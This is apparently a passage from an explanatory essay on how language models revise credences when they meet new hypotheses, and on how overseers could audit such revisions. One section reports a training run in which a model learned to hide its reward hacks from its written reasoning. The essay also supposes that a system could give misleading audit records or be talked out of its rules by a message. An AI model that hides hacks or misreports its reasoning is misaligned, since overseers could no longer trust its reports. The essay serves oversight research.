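Adding "none of the above" to a list of answers tests whether a model can use a catch-all. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested two decision models, Jev and Liquid d1, on lists with every correct answer removed. Without the extra option, their average confidence in the answer they chose was between 0.49 and 0.87. With it, they chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists of randomly chosen answers, but for only 7% to 37% of lists of plausible wrong answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Because these figures only count choices, they don't show whether the odds between the other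 answers stayed the same.

The experiments compare a model's answers to two different lists. They don't involve awareness growth in the full sense, because the models' training data presumably included concepts such as "news about sport", and each call started afresh, with no earlier credence to revise.

### Teaching a model to update

Training can make a model's revisions more Bayesian. In Qiu, Sha and colleagues' *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each recommendation, the model is told which flight the traveller wanted and can use this to infer the traveller's preferences. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant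 to apply Bayes's theorem exactly.

Qiu and colleagues trained three models to imitate either the Bayesian Assistant or an "oracle" that always recommends the right flight. They measured accuracy on new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, imitating the oracle | 50% | 61% |
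| Gemma 2 9B, imitating the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, imitating the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitating the Bayesian Assistant | 55% | 68% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The untrained models learned almost nothing from the traveller's choices. Giving them 30 rounds or asking them to reason step by step did not help much. Training models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant worked better than training them to imitate the oracle, even though the Assistant often recommends the wrong flight in early rounds. A model can learn from the Assistant's mistakes which guesses are reasonable on limited evidence, while the oracle's choices depend on information the model doesn't have. The trained models also improved at recommending hotels and choosing products in an online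 shop.

The experiment measures recommendations, and a model can recommend the right flight even with poor credences. The experiment also fixes the possibilities in advance, since every traveller has one of the 624 sets of preferences. A trained model has learned something like conditionalization, but it would not learn from this task how to handle a traveller who cares about something outside those sets, such as legroom.

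### Letting a program weigh the hypotheses

Another approach uses the language model only to think of hypotheses and leaves the probabilities to a separate program. In Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a user describes a problem in ordinary words, and a language model writes many formal statistical models of it. A program works out what each one implies given the data, then averages the results, giving more weight to models that made the data more probable. Suppose two models gave the data probabilities of 0.020 and 0.005, and now give some claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. If they started equal, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the claim gets

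0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

In Domke's experiments, this often worked better than a plain average, but the weights only compare the models on the list. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) notes that the method assumes one of those models is adequate. If all of them fit badly, the best one can still get nearly all the weight, as in the food inspector's case.

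*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a system that can change its set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is an English description paired with a short program that predicts observations. When new evidence arrives, the system gives it to a language model along with the current hypotheses, and the model proposes a new set. The system scores each proposal against all the evidence so far, as Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend for new hypotheses. Proposals with shorter descriptions get higher priors. This guards against counting evidence twice, because evidence can suggest a hypothesis without raising its prior. It also penalizes a hypothesis that simply lists every observation, provided the list has to appear in the description.

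The ratio rule holds almost automatically here, because adding a hypothesis does not change the priors of the old ones or how well they fit the evidence. For the same reason, a system of this kind would not reproduce the film example, in which the woman had good reason to change the odds between a thriller and a comedy. To do so, it would have to replace its old hypotheses with new versions.

### An experiment on awareness growth

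No published study appears to test directly how a language model revises its credences when it first considers a hypothesis. The main obstacle is that someone has to mention the hypothesis to the model, and the mention can itself be evidence. For example, if an engineer asks a model that is diagnosing a fault whether a certificate has expired, her question may be evidence that it has, because she may have grounds for asking.

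Wording alone affects how much weight a model gives to information. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models everyday situations, then added a sentence that made a conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. In all 15 model configurations, the stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned".

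A direct test could use an invented machine with invented faults, so that the hypothesis introduced later could not have appeared in the model's training data. The researcher would describe a failure and two possible causes, then ask the model for the probability of each cause and of "something else". The researcher would then give the model one of several follow-ups and ask for the probabilities again.

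| Follow-up | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The same question again | Random variation and the effect of asking twice |
| An irrelevant fact of the same length | The effect of any added text |
| A new cause that a computer drew at random from a long list, without regard to this failure | The effect of considering the new cause |
| The same cause, suggested by an engineer who has inspected the machine | The added effect of evidence in the suggestion |

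Another group would see all three causes from the start. The two groups should end up with similar credences if a model scores a hypothesis introduced late against the old evidence as it would have if the hypothesis had been introduced early.

The experiment would need two kinds of new cause. Some should have no bearing on which old cause is more likely, so the odds between the old causes should stay the same. Others should favour one old cause over the other, as the surprise party favoured friendship over an affair, so a model that kept the odds fixed would be wrong. Asking each question in several wordings, as Potash did, would help to distinguish a real revision from an unstable answer.

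## Overseeing a model whose concepts grow

Unlike an experimenter, a person overseeing a model already in use usually can't choose when it first encounters a new hypothesis, and may see only what the model writes down.

### How a model gains concepts

A deployed language model can gain working concepts in several ways. Its developer can train it further, which changes its weights. A long prompt can explain a concept to it for one session without any training, and notes that the model saves and rereads can carry the concept into later sessions. A tool can also return results in terms the model has not been using.

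A model can learn a new word with very little training. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that represent the word. Each training example contained a question, a request for the kind of answer the word named, such as a one-sentence answer, and an answer of that kind. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead worked quite well with the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but far less well with Gemma.

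Gemma could already write one-sentence answers, so the invented word only gave it a new way to trigger that ability. A model can also lack a concept altogether. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. For each concept they found in it, they looked for an earlier version that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They then trained the earlier version on a small set of these positions. On positions it had not seen, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

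The diagnosing system probably had the concept of an expired certificate but did not use it. An overseer could test this by opening a blank session with the same model and asking for common causes of test failures. If the list includes expired certificates, the concept was available, and the overseer can then ask this fresh copy how often they cause failures. Because the copy has not seen today's results, the overseer can use its answer as a prior without counting those results twice. If the list omits expired certificates, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since people also fail to recall things they know. If the concept is new to the model, someone has to explain it to the fresh copy first, and the explanation may convey evidence.

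### What an overseer could check

Each rule for revising credences suggests a record for the model to keep and a check for the overseer to make. These checks are proposals, since no published study appears to have tested them on a deployed model.

| Rule | What the model records | What the overseer checks | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence with known logic | Each entailment it derives | Whether its later credences respect the entailment | The model derives little, or leaves derivations out |
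| Garber's rule | How likely an entailment is under each hypothesis, before deriving it | Whether its new credences follow from these numbers | The numbers are poor, or the model already knew the answer |
| Reverse Bayesianism | Its credences just before and after a new idea | Whether the old odds moved without evidence | The new idea is relevant to the old odds, or takes far too large a share |
| Catch-all reserve | Its credence in a cause not on the list | Whether this exceeds an agreed limit | The model does not suspect that anything is missing |

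A program can do most of the first check. If the record contains the entry "A entails B", the credence in B must never be lower than the credence in A. If the derivation is formal, a proof checker can also confirm the entry. But a model that derives nothing also passes, because its record is empty. To judge whether the model has thought hard enough, the overseer has to compare the record with what a careful reasoner would have derived, perhaps by giving another copy of the model the same problem.

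Under Garber's rule, the overseer can recompute each revision from the credences the model stated in advance. She can also check whether those credences are well calibrated, but she needs many cases to do so. If only half of the entailments to which a model gave 0.8 turn out to hold, the model is overconfident about its derivations. The rule covers only entailments that the model thought of before it derived them. If a model first comes across an entailment while reading a line of code, it has no earlier credence in it for the rule to use.

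The alarm based on reverse Bayesianism needs some tolerance, because language models' stated odds move for no good reason. An overseer might set the tolerance at a factor of 2, just above the typical shifts in Rajput and colleagues' main tests. The alarm will still go off when a new idea properly favours one old hypothesis, as the surprise party did, so it can only prompt the overseer to question the revision. It will also miss some bad revisions, since a system can give a new hypothesis far too much credence and still keep the same odds between the old ones.

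The limit on the catch-all can come from comparing the time a wrong repair wastes with the time it takes to consult an engineer. Suppose a wrong repair wastes an hour and a consultation takes 12 minutes. If the chance of an unlisted cause is above 12/60, or 0.20, that chance alone makes the expected waste more than 12 minutes, so the system should stop and ask.

### One audit record

Suppose the diagnosing system keeps such a record on another morning when eleven checks fail. C again stands for faulty code, M for a faulty test machine and X for an expired certificate.

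| Event | C | M | X | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eleven checks fail | 0.54 | 0.36 | not considered | 0.10 |
| 2. The checks fail again on a second machine | 0.85 | 0.06 | not considered | 0.09 |
| 3. The suspected fault turns out to break only four of the eleven | 0.54 | 0.19 | not considered | 0.27 |
| 4. The system thinks of the certificate | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 5. The system corrects its odds | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
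| 6. Every failed check turns out to contact an outside server | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

Before the rerun, the system recorded a probability of a second failure of 0.9 if the code is faulty, 0.1 if the machine is faulty, and 0.5 if the cause is unlisted. The second row follows from these numbers by conditionalization.

Before reading the new date function, it gave probability 0.8 to "the suspected fault would break exactly these eleven checks" if the code is faulty, and 0.05 otherwise. The derivation shows that the fault would break only four. That result had probability 0.2 if the code is faulty and 0.95 otherwise, so the overseer multiplies:

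C: 0.850 × 0.2 = 0.170

M: 0.063 × 0.95 = 0.060

Unlisted: 0.087 × 0.95 = 0.083

Dividing each by their total of 0.313 gives the third row. The derivation also adds to the record the entailment that seven of the eleven checks would have passed if the suspected fault were the only problem. Those seven failed, so the system must now give that explanation a credence of 0. The 0.54 left for faulty code covers other mistakes in the code.

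The credence in an unlisted cause is now 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the system stops and calls the engineer. This outcome depended heavily on the system's guess that a second failure had a probability of 0.5 under an unlisted cause. If it had guessed 0.1, that credence would now be 0.07 and the system would have continued without calling the engineer.

The engineer asks what else could be wrong, and the system proposes an expired certificate. It gives this hypothesis a credence of 0.20, taken from the reserve. She works out what prior credence, before the rerun, that implies. The system had given the two results so far a joint probability of about 0.18. An expired certificate would make the second failure certain and the failed derivation 0.95 likely, so the implied prior is 0.20 × 0.18/0.95, or about 0.04. This agrees with the estimate from the log of past failures.

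But the odds of faulty code to a faulty machine have dropped from 2.8 to 1.2, a factor of more than 2, which sets off the alarm. The system explains that a machine whose clock runs fast would reject a valid certificate, so thinking of certificates made a faulty machine more plausible. That could be a good reason. But the engineer finds that the second machine's clock is right and the same checks failed there, so the reason doesn't hold, and the system restores the old odds. If she had found that the second machine copies its clock from the first, the change would have been justified and the alarm false.

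The system then looks for what the failed checks have in common and finds that they all contact an outside server. It gives this observation a probability of 0.9 if the certificate has expired, 0.1 if the machine is faulty, and 0.2 otherwise, which produces the last row. The engineer confirms that the system recorded its 0.20 before making this observation, so it has counted the observation only once. She finds that the certificate expired at midnight and renews it, after which all eleven checks pass.

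### When a model stops giving its reasons

The engineer could test the system's reason because the system had written one down. But a model may leave out its real reason, and training can make this more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacks*, ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned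 hacks roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run of a model that was not part of any product. But in a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

An audit record could go wrong in the same way. If a developer trained the diagnosing system to avoid alarms, it might learn to report steady odds even when it would otherwise have reported a change. It is therefore safer to use alarms to prompt a person to look than to penalize the system in training. The overseer can also compare the record with what the system does. If the system reports 0.85 for faulty code but spends its time inspecting the machine, either the report or the behavior is misleading.

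### When the overseer lacks the concept

The engineer already knew what a certificate was, whereas Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn concepts that a machine has and they do not. They represented each concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal activity. Positions from the line of play that AlphaZero preferred score consistently higher (or consistently lower) along that direction than positions from lines it rejected.

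The researchers kept only directions that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's. They then turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

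| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle that a grandmaster missed at first, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later.

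Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and they acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account, describes a concept that did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance in another because Black seemed able to keep extra material.

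An overseer could use the same design. Engineers would predict which failures the system will attribute to its new cause, study some of its answers, and then predict again. Better predictions would show that they had learned to anticipate the system, but the system could still be wrong. AlphaZero's strength at chess was beyond doubt, and engineers can see whether a repair to the tests works. But in a field where results take years, overseers might learn the model's mistakes along with its concepts.

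The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for machine concepts, partly because a familiar word encourages them to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. They trained one such word to stand for answers that Gemma rated highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might also work, but think it would be too cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one.

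A model can sometimes supply the description itself. In the neologism experiments, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what each invented word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description. On average, the descriptions moved Gemma's behaviour 83% of the way to the training examples, compared with 92% for the words themselves. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the description moved it only 32% of the way.

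A description may pass this test and still be of little use to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so an overseer also needs to test whether people who read the description can predict what the model will do.

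New concepts may also cut across old ones. Suppose the diagnosing system stops sorting failures into code and machine faults, and instead gives 0.5 to a timing problem, 0.3 to a missing resource and 0.2 to something else. The engineer still wants to know whether to undo the code change. The system can answer only if it also has a credence in faulty code under each new heading. If these are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5, the answer is

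0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.48.

Until the system makes this translation, its overseer cannot tell whether the old odds have changed. Roussos's proposal for matching old and new possibilities concerns a single agent. The overseer has a similar task across two minds, but she has less information because she cannot inspect the system's new headings as she can her own.

### Goals and commitments in old concepts

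Instructions can lose their meaning in the same way. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to the states or objects in their model of the world, or *ontology*. If such an agent replaces its ontology, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* and argues that agents need a definite procedure for resolving it, because they cannot plan towards a goal until the crisis is resolved.

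Suppose the diagnosing system is told to get all the checks to pass, by someone who assumes that each check consistently passes or consistently fails. The system then discovers that each of its 300 checks passes on 99% of runs, even when nothing is wrong. If all of them must pass in a single run, it will succeed only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If each check only has to pass once, the system can rerun failed checks until they pass, which might hide a real fault. The person who wrote the instruction had neither reading in mind. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help, because the system may have every probability right and still not know what it is supposed to achieve.

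The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* explores a further problem that commitments raise. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looks best from some starting point and keeps to it whatever it learns later. This can pay off when others can predict what the agent will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice faces a driver who moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. Suppose she gets 3 if only he swerves, 1 if only she does, and −5 if they crash. If her policy is to keep going even when he does, he foresees this and swerves, and she gets 3. If her policy is to give way, he keeps going, and she gets 1.

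Now suppose there is also a probability p that the other driver is crazy and never swerves. Always keeping going is then worth

3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p,

which is less than 1 if p is above 1/4. But Alice committed herself before she had thought of crazy drivers. She sees the other driver keep going, which she had been sure would not happen, and the possibility occurs to her. A *closed-minded* agent sticks to its policy. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, and adopts the policy that would have been best from there. If Alice thinks she should have started with 0.4, she swerves.

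An ordinary driver who knows that Alice is open-minded can exploit her open-mindedness by keeping going to make her think of crazy drivers, so that she gives way and gets 1 instead of 3. According to the post, no policy can in general be both the best by the agent's revised view of the starting point and safe from this kind of exploitation. The post favours the best policy, because the safe one requires Alice to keep going, which has an expected value of −0.2 when p is 0.4.

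The post warns that, in practice, competing AI systems may rush to commit before their rivals do, when they have thought of the fewest possibilities. It doesn't say what their overseers should do, and it grants that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example if others respond better to a fixed policy.

The diagnosing system could face a milder version of this problem. It might have a standing rule never to switch off a failing check, then receive a message proposing a new hypothesis under which switching one off would be harmless. If it reconsiders its rules whenever it meets a new idea, anyone with a clever story can talk it out of them, but if it never does, it may keep a rule that a real discovery has made harmful. It could instead refer the hypothesis to the engineer and follow the rule in the meantime. That works when a delay would do little harm and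 the engineer can understand the hypothesis. Alice couldn't do the same, because she has no time to ask anyone.
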